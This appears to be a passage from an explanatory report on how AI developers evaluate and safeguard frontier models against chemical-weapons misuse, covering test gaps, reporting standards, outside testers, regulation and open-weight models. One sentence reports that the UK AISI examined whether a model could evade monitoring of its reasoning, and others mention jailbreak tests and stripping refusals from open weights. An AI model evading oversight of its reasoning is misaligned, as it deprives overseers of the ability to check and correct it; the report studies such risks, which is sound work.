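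Evidence from outside the OPCW also supports the criticism, because it shows that results can differ between fields. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts found expert-level instruction in 69 per cent of the assisted chemical plans but only 19 per cent of the biological ones. Anyone who had used the biological result as a stand-in would have badly underestimated the quality of the chemical instruction. The study found no material uplift in either biology or chemistry, so the stand-in would have matched on that measure, but it would have missed the material uplift found in the radiological arm.

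The two sides are partly answering different questions. Biological misuse could cause more harm at worst than chemical misuse, which is a good reason to spend more on biological tests but isn't evidence that a model's biology scores predict its ability in chemistry.

The lack of chemistry tests has little effect on the classification of a model that already counts as High or CB-1. It matters more at the upper threshold, because a model that is poor at designing proteins might still be good at designing or making chemicals. It also matters for safeguards, which developers design around the risks they have studied. OpenAI says its fixed set of jailbreak tests (attempts to get past a model's refusals) covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, and does not mention chemistry.

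Anthropic's protections for Opus 5 are also narrower in chemistry than they might appear. Anthropic monitors for chemical risks but blocks only high-priority chemical weapons content that is not dual-use. This avoids blocking chemists' legitimate work, but it apparently leaves ambiguous questions, like those in DualChem, to monitoring and the model's judgement. DualChem's results suggest that models judge such questions poorly.

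The tests and judgements of the main developers show how uneven the coverage is:

| Developer and model | Published chemical tests for misuse | Is chemistry separate in the final judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | None among the tests for High and Critical | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Ratings by chemistry experts | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | No dedicated red-teaming | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | WMDP-Chemistry and refusal tests | Chemistry scores reported separately |
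| Amazon, pre-release model | Human study with a chemical arm | Yes |

A modest improvement would be to keep the joint category but require at least one chemical test for each threshold. Developers could then continue to focus mostly on biology and still notice if models' chemical capabilities moved ahead of their biological ones.

### Reporting standards and outside testers

Google DeepMind also ties the release of its models to risk thresholds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4 with the STREAM reporting standard. All three were among the most detailed reports of their time, but Gupta and colleagues write that the work on STREAM found no model report that met the standard's criteria.

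Good reporting lets readers question a decision. OpenAI reports the number of questions, the number of experts behind several baselines, and the scores before and after adjusting for refusals, so outsiders can see that the result on tacit knowledge depends on the adjustment.

Reporting can't replace testing, however. A developer could describe four biology tests perfectly without having run any in chemistry. A brief statement that a test wasn't done can be more useful than pages of results, as when Anthropic said it did no chemical red-teaming for Opus 5.

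Outside testers could fill the gap, but most of their published work on these models is in fields other than chemistry. SecureBio, a non-profit, assessed Astra's biological capabilities. The UK's AISI examined whether Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning, though OpenAI notes that AISI had limited time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's outside evaluators. Frontier Design had earlier run an exercise about a crop disease for Mythos 5.1.

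The two government institutes could do more in chemistry. AISI has given its private chemistry questions to more than 30 models. Its American counterpart partnered with Scale on the DualChem benchmark and helped define its scope. If both institutes ran these tests on every leading model before release, the results would be comparable across developers, unlike most results from companies' own tests. But neither AISI's trends report nor the DualChem announcement sets a score at which a developer must hold back a model.

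Governments also influence the process through law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, with tiers that correspond to CB-1 and CB-2. The company still runs the tests and judges the results itself. A regulator who wanted to challenge a finding on chemistry would need chemical evidence, and for several of these models little has been published.

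Gupta and colleagues cite the "evidence dilemma" that the *International AI Safety Report* describes for policymakers. Governments that act early may impose unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The dilemma is awkward in chemistry because the evidence is growing slowly while the models change every few months. A government could reduce it by funding a chemistry trial, which would be useful whatever the result.

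### When anyone can download the model

All of these decisions depend on the developer being able to add safeguards and keep them in place. Users of an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals and run it without any filter, so a developer can't release such a model as CB-1 with real-time protections. The developer's main choice is whether to release the model at all. It can also try to remove dangerous knowledge first, though others may restore it with further training. Security against theft matters because thieves could also run the model without safeguards.

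AISI estimated in 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months on general tests. If that lag also holds for hazardous chemistry, which nobody seems to have measured, safeguards on a closed model delay attackers' access to similar capabilities by less than a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, so on the same assumption, open models of similar ability would have appeared between September 2025 and January 2026.

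The case for strict safeguards on older closed models is weaker when an attacker could download an equivalent. There is still a case for safeguards on the newest models, because a few months' delay before an equivalent is available gives governments time to tighten controls on materials and developers time to study what the model can do. Some attackers will also use whatever is most convenient and never set up a model of their own.

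The lag also affects how developers measure risk. A comparison with a similar open model, like the one for the Beam model, is a fair way to find out what one more release would add. But if five successive open models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 per cent over the one before, the total increase is:

**1.1⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.61, or 61 per cent**

Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. To detect their combined effect, evaluators would also have to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as people using the internet without AI.
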